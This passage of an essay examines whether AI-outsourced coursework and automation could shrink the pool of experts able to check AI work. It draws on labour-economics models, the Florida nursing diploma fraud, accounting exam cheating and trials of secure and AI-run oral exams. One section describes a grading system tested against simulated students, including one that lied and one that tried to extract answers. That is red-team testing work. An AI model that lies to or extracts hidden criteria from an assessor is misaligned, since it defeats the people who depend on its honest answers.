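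In one version of their formula for checking, Catalini and colleagues let wages rise faster than experience to explain why companies can't afford expert checking in difficult fields. If wages rise with the square of experience, for example, an expert with twice the experience costs twice as much per check. But the same formula implies that checking gets cheaper as a profession loses experience, whereas the missing junior loop is supposed to make it more expensive. To fix this, they would need to let wages rise with the scarcity of experts as well as with experience.

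### Who novices learn from

Ide (2026) argues in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* that automation could slow the growth of expertise even if every junior kept a job. In his model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. Each working expert needs several novices to do the routine tasks that machines can't. The best experts therefore train several successors each, and their methods spread.

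If each working expert needs *n* novices, output grows by a factor of *n*^θ per generation in the long run, where θ measures how far the very best experts stand out from the rest. In Ide's numerical example, *n* is 1.7 and θ is 0.5, so output grows by about 30% a generation. Better machines then reduce *n* to 1.2.

Output at first jumps by 68%, because the machines are more productive than the novices they replace, and the novices the best experts no longer need go to weaker experts, who previously couldn't afford staff. The share of experts who train anyone rises from 59% to 83%. Every novice still has a job, but the average mentor is worse, and growth falls to about 10% a generation. After three generations, output is about what it would have been without the new machines, and after four it is 16% lower.

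Novices would pay to stay with the best experts if they could. Ide assumes that novices have no savings and can't borrow, because a bank can't inspect or repossess what they learn. They can pay only by accepting lower wages, and wages can't fall below zero. The best experts may therefore automate a job even when its value as training is greater than the gain from automating it.

The result reverses if automation frees enough of the best experts' time. In the example, an expert who needs 1.2 novices per project instead of 1.7 must run at least 42% more projects to train as many people. Experts won't run that many more if the machines are only slightly better than novices, since they then save little supervision, or if supervising the remaining novices still takes most of the expert's time. Technology that creates new work for novices also speeds up growth, and automating tasks that teach nothing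 does no harm. An expert with fewer novices may teach each of them better.

Ide cites two studies that support the idea that it matters whom juniors work with. Emanuel and others found that younger engineers at a large American company got more feedback when they sat near experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code. Oyer found that economists who finished their training in a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and did less research for years afterwards. Neither study involved AI. Ide's only evidence that AI is sending juniors to weaker mentors is press reports of graduates joining smaller firms.

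In the model, all novices start out identical and learn everything their mentor knows. If this were literally true, premise 5 would be false, because a graduate who had outsourced her whole degree would catch up completely under a good mentor. The assumption is a reasonable simplification for studying automation, but a trainee who never learned basic statistics is unlikely to follow an expert's reasoning about a clinical trial. If preparation affects how much novices learn from their mentors, outsourced coursework would slow the spread of expertise even when the best experts train as many people as before.

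### When employers still gain from training juniors

Garicano and Rayo ask in *Training in the Age of AI* (2025) when an employer still has reason to train anyone. Juniors have traditionally done routine work for less than it was worth in exchange for training. Rayo says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing". Garicano's Silicon Continent essay *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that bills a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which covers her salary while she learns. If AI can review the contracts, she has much less to offer the firm in return for training.

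AI also makes fully trained people more productive, which gives employers more reason to train them. Garicano and Rayo capture both effects in one ratio, which they define in an earlier summary as the value of a trained graduate working with AI divided by the value of what AI produces alone. If the ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable as before AI. If it is below *e*, the employer has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end training altogether.

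Suppose AI alone produces legal work worth $100,000 a year and a fully trained lawyer using it produces $300,000. The ratio is 3, so training lawyers is still profitable. If AI alone then improves to $200,000 and the lawyer to $500,000, the ratio falls to 2.5. The lawyer produces more than before, but training may be less profitable for the firm. These figures are invented, and a firm would have to measure both values to find its own ratio.

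The argument assumes that juniors cannot pay for training up front or make a binding promise to pay later. A contract to stay on at lower pay after training, or a public subsidy, would weaken the result. Silicon Continent mentions a Singaporean scheme that refunds employers up to 90% of wage costs for certified training.

Rayo prefers a third remedy, in which universities prepare graduates so that from their first day at work they add to what AI can produce alone. Outsourced coursework undermines this, because a graduate who can do no more than the chatbot that wrote her assignments would need teaching before she could add anything. Some firms that would have trained well-prepared graduates might then decide that training is no longer profitable, and graduates who did their own coursework would lose the chance to be trained too.

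### How the same technology could help or harm

Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, describe an economy with two possible outcomes. Workers learn through the tasks they perform and later become managers, who use AI to create new tasks. If plenty of tasks remain for people, workers learn quickly and become skilled managers, who create more work for the next generation to learn from. If AI does most entry-level tasks, workers learn little, so fewer become skilled managers and little new work is created.

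Both situations can persist under the same conditions. Cheaper AI speeds up learning in the first but slows it further in the second, which eventually leads to what Afrouzi and colleagues call a "human-capital trap". No single firm can get the economy out of this trap, because skilled workers can move to other firms and one firm's hiring barely affects how much everyone learns. Afrouzi and colleagues propose taxing profits from automation and subsidising the creation of new tasks at the same rate.

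The trap requires strong effects from on-the-job learning, because the model has only one outcome when those effects are weak. The theory also doesn't determine which outcome an economy will reach, so it is more useful for explaining how a decline could last than for predicting one.

In a related model by Acemoglu and others, a doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis also adds a little to what the profession knows. People who rely on AI stop making these contributions, and the AI eventually gets worse too, because it draws on the same knowledge. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that knowledge collapses in this model only if people cut their effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs. College students' time on word problems fell by about a quarter, relative to graph problems, after ChatGPT's release. That is a substantial cut, but nobody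 knows whether it is large enough to cause such a collapse, or whether the same students would cut back similarly at work.

### An illustrative stock model

A loss of learning would take decades to spread through a profession. The following calculation is illustrative, because nobody has measured the rates it uses.

Suppose 1,000 people graduate in a subject each year. Ten percent of those who did their own coursework become experts, compared with 4% of those who outsourced it, and 3% of experts retire each year. If nobody outsources, the profession gains 100 experts a year and levels off at about 3,333, when about 100 also retire each year.

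Now suppose 30% of students start to outsource. The profession gains 70 experts from the 700 who did the work and 12 from the 300 who didn't, or 82 in total. After *t* years, it has

2,733 + 600 × 0.97^*t* experts.

After ten years the number of working experts is 3,176, a fall of about 5%. In the long run it falls by 18%, to 2,733, but the first half of that loss takes about 23 years. A different retirement rate would change the speed of the decline but not its final size, which matches the percentage fall in new experts. If graduates need another ten years to become experts, the decline starts ten years later. The number of working experts could therefore show little decline until long after students had stopped learning.

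Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, use a similar equation, in which next year's senior workers are those who stay plus the juniors who learn enough to join them. But in their model, employers respond to shortages. When AI makes workers more productive, firms may freeze junior hiring, run short of senior staff some years later, and then hire juniors in large numbers. The ratio of juniors to seniors eventually returns to its earlier level, though people who graduated during the freeze may have missed their chance at a junior job. If AI instead helps juniors learn faster, firms permanently need fewer of them for each senior.

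Employers could respond to outsourced coursework in the same way. If 18% fewer graduates become experts, employers would need to hire about 22% more graduates to get the same number of experts. Friebel and colleagues assume that there are enough potential juniors to hire and that all of them are equally likely to learn the job. That may be true of a popular profession, but a field with few applicants would have nobody extra to hire.

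### Whether outsourcers would have become experts anyway

The stock model assumes that students who outsource their coursework would otherwise have done as well as everyone else. That may be wrong, because students with little interest in a subject have more reason to outsource the work.

Suppose the 300 who outsource would have had a 5% chance of becoming experts even if they had done all their coursework. Outsourcing lowers that to 4%, so the profession loses three experts a year instead of 18. The other 700 must then have about a 12% chance for the total without outsourcing to remain at 100. A researcher comparing the two groups would find that 12% of those who did their own coursework and 4% of those who outsourced it became experts, and might attribute the whole eight-point gap to outsourcing when it had caused only one point.

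The students who outsource could also be more promising than average. Palazzo and colleagues found that the MIT students who copied most had done as well as their classmates on a first-day test, and Strömberg and colleagues found the largest losses among the strongest Chinese pupils. Neither study followed students into their careers, but both suggest that outsourcing may affect some who would otherwise have become experts.

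AI could also offset the loss by helping students who do their own coursework. In several trials, students who had access to AI did better later, when they worked without it, especially if they had used it for explanations. If AI tutoring raised the chance of becoming an expert from 10% to about 12.6% for students who do their own work, the profession would gain as many experts from them as it lost from students who outsource theirs.

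| Illustrative case | New experts a year | Total after ten years | Total in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outsources | 100 | no change | no change |
| 30% outsource, average students | 82 | −5% | −18% |
| 30% outsource, would have had a 5% chance | 97 | −1% | −3% |
| 30% outsource, would have had a 15% chance | 67 | −9% | −33% |
| 30% outsource, AI tutoring raises the others' chance to 13% | 103 | +1% | +3% |

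The two cases with a 5% and a 15% chance start from the same total of 100, and in both cases 4% of the students who outsource become experts. Researchers couldn't distinguish the two cases with surveys that only measure how many students outsource. They would need to know how capable and committed the students were before they began outsourcing.

### How many experts oversight needs

An 18% fall would matter much more for some kinds of oversight than for others. An expert writes the answers to a medical test for AI systems once, and developers can then use them to check millions of outputs. A few excellent people may be enough for such work. For example, specialists vetted the short formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and computers checked the proof in November 2026. But approving scans or contracts one at a time takes more people as the number of cases grows. Catalini and colleagues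 point out that someone who can judge one AI agent's output may be unable to keep up with a hundred working at once.

Organisations can respond by checking a smaller share of the work. Suppose an AI system writes a million reports a year, and experts check 10% of them at half an hour each. That takes 50,000 hours, or about 33 experts working 1,500 hours a year. If the system later writes ten million reports and experts check only 2%, the organisation needs about 67 experts, twice as many as before. Changes in demand of this size could easily outweigh the stock model's 18% fall in supply.

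If oversight needs only a small elite, the fall in supply does less harm. The best 1% of the 3,333 experts is about 33 people. If outsourcing affects all levels equally, about 27 people of that standard remain in the long run, and the next-best candidates, who may be nearly as good, fill the other six posts. But nobody can identify the future elite when they start university, so a profession still has to teach many students well to find them. In Ide's model, the best experts also matter as teachers, so losing a few affects everyone they would have trained.

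Demand for experts could rise or fall. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that it matters which tasks a company automates. If AI takes over the simpler parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise, fewer people qualify for it, and their wages rise. If AI takes over the hardest parts, more people can do the remaining work and wages tend to fall. A lawyer's judgment would therefore become more valuable if AI drafted her routine letters, but less valuable if AI gave sound advice on difficult cases.

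*The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, predicts that senior scientists, doctors and judges will still need deep expertise even if AI does the routine work. Garicano's essay suggests that each of them may be able to oversee far more work than before, so fewer would be needed. Catalini and colleagues add that experts who correct an AI's mistakes also produce the data that developers use to automate the experts' own work, which they call the "codifier's curse". By this reasoning, a shortage of experts in one field might last only until AI learns enough from those who remain, though developers would still need a way to check that it had.

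Companies could hire fewer experts even if AI needed just as much checking. Catalini and colleagues predict that companies will pay for expert checks where they are liable for mistakes, as in healthcare and finance, and will often skip them where the harm falls on other people or takes years to appear. A hospital that pays damages for missed cancers has good reason to keep radiologists, but a company whose AI gives thousands of customers slightly bad pension advice may never hire anyone who could notice the mistakes, so it wouldn't report a shortage of experts.

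## Cases of professional credentials gained without the learning

Premise 6, that credentials fail to filter out people who did not learn, is hard to test on ordinary graduates because nobody knows which of them outsourced their coursework. But in some fraud cases, investigators have identified people who got the credential without completing the course.

### Nurses with bought diplomas

To become a registered nurse in the United States, a candidate normally has to graduate from an approved programme and pass a national licensing exam. In January 2023, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Florida announced charges against 25 people (*Fraudulent Nursing Diploma Scheme Leads to Federal Charges Against 25 Defendants*). The defendants allegedly sold more than 7,600 fake diplomas and transcripts from three Florida nursing schools to people who had not completed the courses.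 Investigators called the case Operation Nightingale.

The schools were accredited, which made the fraud hard to spot. The California Board of Registered Nursing, for example, accepts transcripts only from the nursing programme itself so that applicants can't forge them, but this doesn't prevent the programme from issuing false ones.

The charges concerned the diplomas, not cheating on the exam. The buyers still had to pass the exam, so the case gives some idea of how well a final exam filters people who haven't done the coursework.

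Officials gave conflicting figures for how many passed. Omar Pérez Aybar of the federal health department's Office of Inspector General estimated that 37%, or about 2,800 people, did (Levenson, 2023, *7,600 Fake Nursing Diplomas Were Sold in Scheme, U.S. Says*). The Associated Press (2023), in *Over 7,600 fraudulent nursing degrees are circulating in the American healthcare system*, puts the number at about 2,400.

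Buyers in a later case did much better on the exam. *Fraud Charges Filed Against 12 Defendants in Phase II of Operation Nightingale* (2025) describes the second phase of the investigation, which covered about 7,300 further diplomas. Carleen Noreus, one of the school operators, pleaded guilty in June 2026. According to the prosecutors' announcement, *Owner of Two South Florida Nursing Schools Pleads Guilty*, she was responsible for 2,956 of the fake diplomas, and about 2,274 of the buyers passed the exam.

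| Source of the diplomas | Fake diplomas | Buyers who passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three schools, exposed in 2023 | more than 7,600 | 2,400 to 2,800 | 32% to 37% |
| Noreus's two schools | 2,956 | about 2,274 | 77% |

### What the pass rates show

In the first group, at least 63% of buyers didn't pass the exam. The exam may have stopped fewer than that, because some buyers may never have taken it. Some of those who failed might also have failed after a genuine course. The figures don't show how many attempts the successful buyers needed, so comparing the 77% with the share of ordinary graduates who pass on their first attempt would be misleading.

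Pérez Aybar told Levenson that many buyers had already worked in health care, for example as nursing assistants. Others held genuine licences as practical nurses, a more junior grade, and wanted to become registered nurses. The Miami Herald reports in *Nursing school operator pleads guilty to selling fake diplomas in South Florida* that Noreus and her associates coached students for the exam, and that coaching and nursing experience helped many pass.

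Suppose 40 of 100 buyers are experienced practical nurses, of whom 80% pass, and the other 60 have no training, of whom 10% pass. Then 38 buyers pass, 32 of them experienced, and the exam stops 54 of the 60 untrained buyers. If instead none of the 100 had any training and 38 passed, the exam would be a much weaker filter. The overall pass rate is 38% in both examples, and neither the prosecutors nor the nursing boards have published pass rates by previous experience.

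The exam also exposed some of the schools. A 2023 announcement, *Fraudulent Nursing Diploma Scheme Leads to Federal Convictions*, attributes the closure of two schools to their students' excessive failure rates. One was the Palm Beach School of Nursing, which Florida's nursing board shut down in 2017, according to Becker's ASC Review. A university could be caught the same way if its graduates failed much more often than those of other universities. But if students at every university outsource about equally, no university will stand out.

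### What the nursing boards did

State boards received the buyers' names and reached very different decisions. Fortune (2023) reports early figures for several states, and Black Enterprise reports a later figure for Connecticut.

| State | Action |
|---|---|
| Washington | rescinded 17 licences and refused 4 applications |
| Delaware | annulled 26 licences |
| Georgia | asked 22 nurses to surrender their licences |
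| Texas | began cases against 23 nurses, who could keep working meanwhile |
| Connecticut | nearly 100 nurses surrendered or lost their licences |

The Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025) reports that Maryland's board found no cause to discipline 205 of the 259 nurses and applicants it examined. Three nurses lost the right to practise in the state, three gave up their licences, and the board voted to charge seven more. Twelve applicants withdrew, and the board closed three cases without action. It was still missing the documents for the other 26.

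Some of the 205 clearances may have gone to people who did the course, since the schools also had real students. CBS News reports that New York's licensing office expected some of the 903 licensees from these schools to have attended the required hours. Other nurses may have kept their licences because the board couldn't prove fraud. In 2024, state auditors said the Maryland board couldn't document that it had investigated any of the 259, of whom 131 had been working in the state's health system. The board disputed this and later found most of the records.

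Employers didn't reliably catch the fraud either. The US Department of Veterans Affairs removed 89 of its nurses from patient care after federal officials alerted it. The national council of nursing boards has since issued guidance to help educators and employers spot fraudulent transcripts (AONL, 2024, *NCSBN releases fraud detection guidance*). Transcript checks can't identify a graduate who enrolled, attended and outsourced her assignments, because her transcript is genuine.

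### Whether patients came to harm

In January 2023, Pérez Aybar said investigators had found no evidence that the nurses had harmed patients. Veterans Affairs had found no evidence of harm by its 89 nurses, and the Oregon State Board of Nursing (2023) said in its *Official Statement* that it had received no reports of harm involving the roughly six licensees it had identified.

Prosecutors have since alleged that a nurse who bought her diploma "contributed" to a patient's death. According to court papers described in the Miami Herald article *South Florida nursing-school scandal heads to its end*, she took a few classes part-time at one of Noreus's schools, bought the diploma and passed the exam in early 2021. In August 2023, at a hospital in St. Louis, she allegedly failed to care properly for a patient with an irregular heartbeat and to alert the doctor or the nurse in charge in time. Noreus's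 lawyer said her mistakes had nothing to do with his client, and the judge limited what the prosecutor could ask about them at trial.

Nurses with genuine degrees make fatal mistakes too, so a single case can't show that missing training was the cause. The earlier statements are equally weak evidence that the nurses were safe. None of these agencies reported comparing the buyers' error rates with those of similar colleagues, and a hospital that records a late call to a doctor has no particular reason to check the nurse's diploma.

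The alleged mistake, however, involves a skill that a written exam tests poorly. A candidate can learn from a revision book that a nurse should report a dangerous heart rhythm, but noticing one and acting on it during a busy shift takes practice. The exam was never meant to replace the course, which the licensing system relies on to teach this skill. Florida requires nursing programmes to spend at least half of the curriculum on hands-on clinical training.

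### Cheating on accounting exams

Auditors already do a kind of oversight by checking whether companies' accounts are accurate. In 2019, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the accounting firm KPMG $50 million, partly because its auditors had shared answers to internal training tests. Some had also changed a number in a web link to lower the pass mark, and sometimes passed with less than 25% of their answers correct.

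The SEC fined another large firm, EY, $100 million in 2022. The SEC found that 49 of EY's audit staff had sent or received answers to an ethics exam for accountants between 2017 and 2021. Hundreds more had cheated on courses they needed to keep their licences. EY also admitted misleading SEC investigators about whether it had a current cheating problem. In 2024, the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million after finding that hundreds of staff, including senior leaders, had shared answers to training tests.

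Despite these findings, the firms' auditors may have been able to do their jobs. The misconduct concerned the ethics exam and internal or continuing training, not the main papers of the American accounting exam, which candidates sit in supervised test centres. Some EY staff said they had cheated because they were too busy, and they may have known the material. But others said they had repeatedly failed the tests, so the firm's training records credited them with knowledge they had been unable to demonstrate.

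Remote exams have a similar weakness. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a British accountancy body with about half a million students worldwide, introduced them during the pandemic. In December 2025, it announced that from March 2026 candidates would have to sit its exams in person unless they had exceptional circumstances. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, told the Financial Times that cheating was becoming more sophisticated faster than ACCA could improve its safeguards, and the newspaper linked the decision to AI.

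ACCA's decision is good evidence that an experienced examiner no longer trusted remote supervision enough to certify accountants with it. It doesn't show how many candidates had cheated, or how many of them couldn't have passed honestly. In-person exams aren't automatically secure either, since a candidate may be able to bring in a device such as smart glasses.

### How much a final exam can filter

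Even limited cheating can undo much of an exam's benefit. Suppose 700 of 1,000 candidates have learned the subject and 300 have outsourced too much of their coursework to learn it. A secure exam passes 630 of the first group (90%) and 60 of the second (20%). About 9% of those who pass haven't learned the subject, compared with 30% of all candidates. If half of the 300 find a way to cheat and all of them pass, the number of unprepared candidates who pass rises from 60 to 180. That is 22% of everyone who passes, so most of the improvement is lost.

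An exam might also prevent some outsourcing, because students who expect to work unaided have a reason to practise. But the Chinese pupils whom Strömberg and colleagues followed sat closed-book exams every month, and many still seem to have outsourced their homework. Other students might outsource for years and then cram, which could be enough to pass an exam on facts. The Florida case suggests that a few months of coaching can also get some people through an exam meant to follow a two-year course.

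Premise 6 is therefore too strong for professions with a secure and demanding exam. Medicine, law, nursing and accountancy have licensing exams, and even an imperfect exam probably stops many people who learned very little. An exam is much less likely to stop someone who learned the standard answers but not how to recognise an unusual case, and recognising unusual cases may be the harder part of checking an AI's work.

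Many overseers will come from fields with no such exam. Most programmers and research scientists don't need a licence, so employers rely on degrees, interviews, references and samples of past work. A sample of past work may show only what the applicant can do with AI, and an online hiring test is open to the same cheating as a remote exam. A software company can still ask applicants to find the fault in a program in person, without AI. But each company decides for itself whether to do this, and one that expects its programmers to use AI all day may see little reason to.

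### Why exposed cases are a biased sample

The nursing fraud came to light because it left evidence that outsourced coursework usually doesn't. According to the Miami Herald, the investigation began with a tip from Maryland and led to an FBI undercover operation. The schools had issued thousands of false transcripts and taken millions of dollars, and investigators could compile lists of buyers. A student who uses a chatbot for most of her assignments needs no accomplice and may leave no record of a payment. Counting exposed frauds therefore can't show how common credentials gained without the learning are.

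The way cases come to light can also distort the pass rates. A regulator has a reason to investigate a school whose students keep failing. A school that sells diplomas mainly to experienced nurses, or coaches its buyers well, can avoid scrutiny for longer. This might partly explain why the buyers in the second phase did much better, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. If it does, the 37% figure makes the exam look like a better filter than it was, because it comes from schools that were unusually easy to notice.

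Evidence of harm has the opposite bias. A death prompts an investigation, and a prosecutor has good reason to mention it in court, while nobody writes a report about a nurse with a bought diploma who does her job well. Some nurses may also have made small mistakes that nobody connected with their training.

The buyers also differ from most students who outsource coursework. They skipped nearly the whole course, whereas a typical student outsources part of her coursework and still attends lectures and sits exams. But many of the buyers had years of experience on hospital wards, which a 21-year-old graduate lacks. The 37% and 77% pass rates are therefore a poor guide to how many students who outsource coursework would pass a licensing exam.

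## Trials of assessments meant to certify competence

Where there is no licensing exam, employers rely heavily on the degree, and much of a degree may depend on essays and problem sets that a chatbot can do. Universities have been testing more secure assessments, which would weaken premise 6 if they worked.

### Validity and changes to the task

In *Validity matters more than cheating* (2024), Dawson, Bearman and colleagues argue that universities should first ask whether an assessment's results support the claims people base on them. They treat cheating as one of several threats to validity. Even if an exam on the history of sorting algorithms were perfectly secure, a high mark wouldn't show that a student can sort a list. A mark can also be too low if a student who understands the subject runs out of time or freezes in front of an examiner.

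Catching cheats does little to improve an assessment's validity unless the university catches nearly all of them. Suppose 100 students in a class of 300 outsource an essay and the university punishes 20. An employer reading the other 280 marks can't tell which 80 belong to students who outsourced the work.

*Talk is cheap* (Corbin, Dawson and Liu, 2025) distinguishes two ways of changing assessment in response to AI. Discursive changes tell students what they may do, for example by labelling each assignment red, amber or green. Structural changes alter the task so that the result doesn't depend on students obeying. An instruction to use a chatbot for planning but not for writing is discursive. It relies on students obeying, because nobody can see whether they did. Having students write the argument in class and answer questions about it is structural.

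Discursive rules, which depend on students choosing to follow them, do affect some students. In the survey of seven UK universities, two-thirds of AI users said they would stop if told to. But a certificate has to be reliable for the remaining third as well. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), a review of misconduct procedures at 140 universities, reports that universities increasingly rely on students' declarations, oral examinations and admissions of misconduct. A signed declaration helps a university punish a student who lied only if the university can show that the student lied.

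Before ChatGPT, Bretag, Harper and colleagues surveyed 14,086 students and 1,147 teaching staff at eight Australian universities to find tasks that students would not outsource (*Contract cheating and assessment design*, 2019). Students rated four kinds of task as the least likely to be outsourced: work done in class, oral examinations, tasks personalised to the student, and reflections on a work placement. Staff set these tasks less often than others.

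The survey measured what students thought likely, not what they did, and AI has since weakened half of the assessments it listed. A hired writer needed a long briefing to produce a convincing reflection on a student's hospital placement or an essay about her home town, but a chatbot can now write either in a minute from a few notes. In-class work and oral examinations have held up better because somebody watches the student do them.

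### Supervised written exams

In a supervised exam, staff check candidates' identities, control what they bring in and watch them until they hand in their answers. One supervisor can watch dozens of people, so this is a cheap way to guard against cheating in a large class.

Secure assessments can still be marked inconsistently. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) reviews evidence going back to studies from 1912 and 1913, in which teachers marking identical exam papers differed by dozens of points. In a more recent study, 28 people marked introductory programming work with the same rubric and hardly agreed with one another. They were also inconsistent when they marked the same work again. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, but a student who can recognise the right diagnosis in a list of five may not think of it unprompted.

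Times Higher Education's *Nine in 10 UK undergraduates now using AI in assessments* reports a warning from the Higher Education Policy Institute that students can also use AI before an exam to prepare answers if the questions are predictable. A student who memorises a chatbot's essay on the causes of inflation and writes it out in the exam has broken no rule, but her mark reflects her memory more than her understanding of economics.

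Smart glasses, which can give the wearer access to an AI assistant, threaten the security of in-person exams. After a New Zealand case in 2026, an assessment expert warned that wearable AI had dealt exams in their present form a "death blow", according to Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026). The expert called the case the tip of the iceberg and doubted that banning the devices would solve the problem. One case can't show how common such cheating is. But if universities base most marks on in-person exams because they trust them, undetected cheating in those exams will do more damage than it did when they counted for little. Stricter checks would also burden the many candidates who need ordinary glasses to read the paper.

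The rules for combining marks can make a secure exam ineffective. Suppose a course counts coursework for 60% and an exam for 40%, with an overall pass mark of 40. A student who outsources the coursework and gets 65 for it already has 39 marks, so she needs only 2.5 out of 100 on the exam to pass the course. The university can prevent this by requiring students to pass the exam separately. Without that rule, the exam certifies almost nothing about the lowest-scoring students.

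### Oral examinations

In an oral examination, or viva, an examiner asks a student about her work or the subject and follows up on her answers. The follow-up questions make it hard to succeed with a memorised answer. Challen and Zilles count in-person oral exams among the few formats a chatbot can't complete for a student. European business schools have been bringing oral exams back, according to Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026).

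Oral exams also make it matter less who wrote the work. If a student had a chatbot design her project but then studied it until she could defend every choice for half an hour, she has learned a good deal about it, and an examiner who passes her has judged her understanding correctly. She may still be unable to design the next project herself, so the examiner should also give her an unfamiliar problem.

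Oral exams are harder to keep consistent than written exams because every student gets slightly different questions. Examiners can standardize them by reading from a rubric, but Challen and Zilles point out that this gives up much of the flexibility that made the oral format worthwhile. They also cite an instructor who spent 20 hours of a final-exam week examining 40 students. Courses with hundreds of students have managed by using teams of trained teaching assistants who award only a pass or a fail. Students in those courses responded well across demographic groups, and their stress fell after their first oral exam.

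### Oral exams run by AI

Two American universities have tried to cut the cost of oral exams by having AI ask the questions. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes final exams for a product-management course at New York University. Students had been handing in thoughtful written work, but many couldn't explain a single decision in it when questioned in class. In autumn 2025 and spring 2026, 73 students took an oral exam with an AI voice agent that asked about their project and then about a case from the course. The average exam lasted 22 minutes in the first term and 30 in the second.

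Three AI models from different companies then scored each transcript from 0 to 4 on five criteria. Each model first graded alone, then read the other two models' scores and reasons and could revise its own scores. A final model combined the results.

| Scores from the three models, all criteria | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, before reading one another's | 29% | 49% |
| Identical, after | 74% | 86% |
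| Two or more points apart, before | 11% | 1% |
| Two or more points apart, after | 1% | 0% |

In the first round, a grade could depend heavily on which model gave it. In autumn, Google's Gemini gave an average of 16.3 out of 20 and Anthropic's Claude gave 13.0 for the same exams. The models agreed more closely later, but by then each had read the other two's opinions, so their judgments were no longer independent. Ipeirotis and Rizakos think the models changed their grades because of evidence from the transcripts, but they can't rule out that the models simply moved towards one another. Three models can also agree on a wrong grade, so their grades need to be compared with those of good human examiners or with how students later perform.

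NYU's Stern School of Business reports that most students agreed the exam tested what they understood. But an exam taken at home is much less secure than the same conversation in a supervised room. Fortune (2026) reports that students logged in from home at a time of their choosing and were greeted by a voice cloned from a professor. They had to record themselves by webcam, which deters cheating, but a recording shows only what is in front of the camera.

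Challen and Zilles tested a typed, conversational assessment with 11 students in an AI literacy course at the University of Illinois, first for practice and then, in May 2026, as a supervised exam. One AI agent held the conversation without access to the rubric, so students couldn't get it to reveal the grading criteria. A second agent, hidden from the students, used the rubric to grade their answers.

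Before the students used the system, Challen and Zilles tested it on 11 simulated students played by AI models, including one who lied confidently and one who tried to extract the answers. A model told to play an ignorant student tends to know the subject anyway, so they invented a scientific method, the "Korvath Procedure", that no model could have read about. They revised the system until every simulated student got the intended grade, so that result is only limited evidence that the system grades accurately. When they reviewed the transcripts from real students, they found that they needed to improve the follow-up questions and make sure that students got no credit for ideas the interviewer had supplied.

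The Illinois rubric gives a student full credit for a point she volunteers, but only partial credit if the interviewer has to ask for it specifically. This stops students from earning marks by repeating hints. It could also unfairly penalise a student who knows the answer but has learned to say only what she is asked for.

### Fluency and fairness

Examiners may mark how well a student speaks when they mean to mark what she knows. *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence* (Hurst, 2026) argues that marking schemes often reward "confident delivery" or a prompt answer. About 1% of adults stammer, and for them a long pause reflects how they produce speech, not how well they understand the question. Giving such a student 25% more time doesn't help if she is blocked on a word, and excusing her from the exam deprives her of practice in communicating.

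Hurst recommends removing fluency from the criteria unless the course teaches public speaking. This would improve validity and has no obvious drawback. He also suggests recorded presentations followed by written questions that students answer in their own time. That would help students who stammer, but it would remove most of the security, because a student with a day to reply can ask a chatbot. A live typed exam in a supervised room, like the one in Illinois, might suit students who stammer better, though it could disadvantage slow typists.

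Oral exams can also disadvantage students who do not stammer. Wright and Ji (2026), in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, warn that some students arrive with years of practice in academic conversation and others with almost none. Marion Heron of the University of Surrey, whom they interviewed, says of departments that have introduced presentations and orals, "They're assessing it, but they're not teaching it." Even if examiners ignore how polished an answer sounds, students still have to show their understanding by speaking. Universities can give everyone practice orals first, but this adds to the cost.

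### What it costs to examine 300 students

The following estimate allows half an hour per student, based on the instructor who examined 40 people in 20 hours, and uses Ipeirotis and Rizakos's rate of $25 an hour for human examiners. The other figures are assumptions. A written exam needs one supervisor per 50 students for two and a half hours, and each script takes 20 minutes to mark. For the typed AI exam, two people supervise each group of 30 for an hour, and a person checks 10% of the transcripts, spending half an hour on each. The AI costs $0.25 per student, about what Challen and Zilles paid.

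| Exam for 300 students | Staff hours | Total cost | Cost per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written, one marker | 115 | $2,875 | about $10 |
| Oral, one examiner | 150 | $3,750 | $12.50 |
| Oral, two examiners | 300 | $7,500 | $25 |
| Typed AI exam, supervised | 35 | $950 | about $3 |

An oral exam with one examiner takes close to the same staff time per student as a written exam, because most of the time spent on a written exam goes to marking. If professors examine at $75 an hour, an oral with two examiners costs $75 per student, which is little compared with the cost of a year at university.

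Finding enough examiners at the same time may be harder than paying them. If each can examine for five hours a day over a ten-day exam period, the university needs six people for 300 orals with two examiners each. If the students take eight courses a year and every course adds an oral, it needs 48 people. AI-run oral exams avoid this bottleneck, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos put their full price at about $3.40 per half hour once a university exceeds what its subscription covers. Writing the questions and rubric took them another four to eight hours.

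### Observed practical work

Some skills can be assessed only by watching students use them. In a typical clinical exam, students move between several timed stations, where examiners score them on tasks such as examining a patient, reading a heart trace or explaining a diagnosis to an actor. A computing department could watch students find a fault in an unfamiliar program, and a chemistry department could watch them run an experiment.

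Outsourcing an observed clinical exam is difficult because the student has to be there and do the task. The exam can also test skills that a written exam tests poorly, such as noticing a dangerous heart rhythm. But people who know they are being watched take more care than they might on a busy ward, so even a good result shows only what a student can do while being watched.

Examiners are again a source of error. Challen and Zilles cite research on the clinical exam for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians, which found that differences in examiners' strictness alone changed the pass or fail result for about one candidate in 25. Another study, of five medical schools, found low agreement between pairs of examiners who scored the same performance. Using a different examiner at each station helps, because one harsh examiner then affects only part of a candidate's result.

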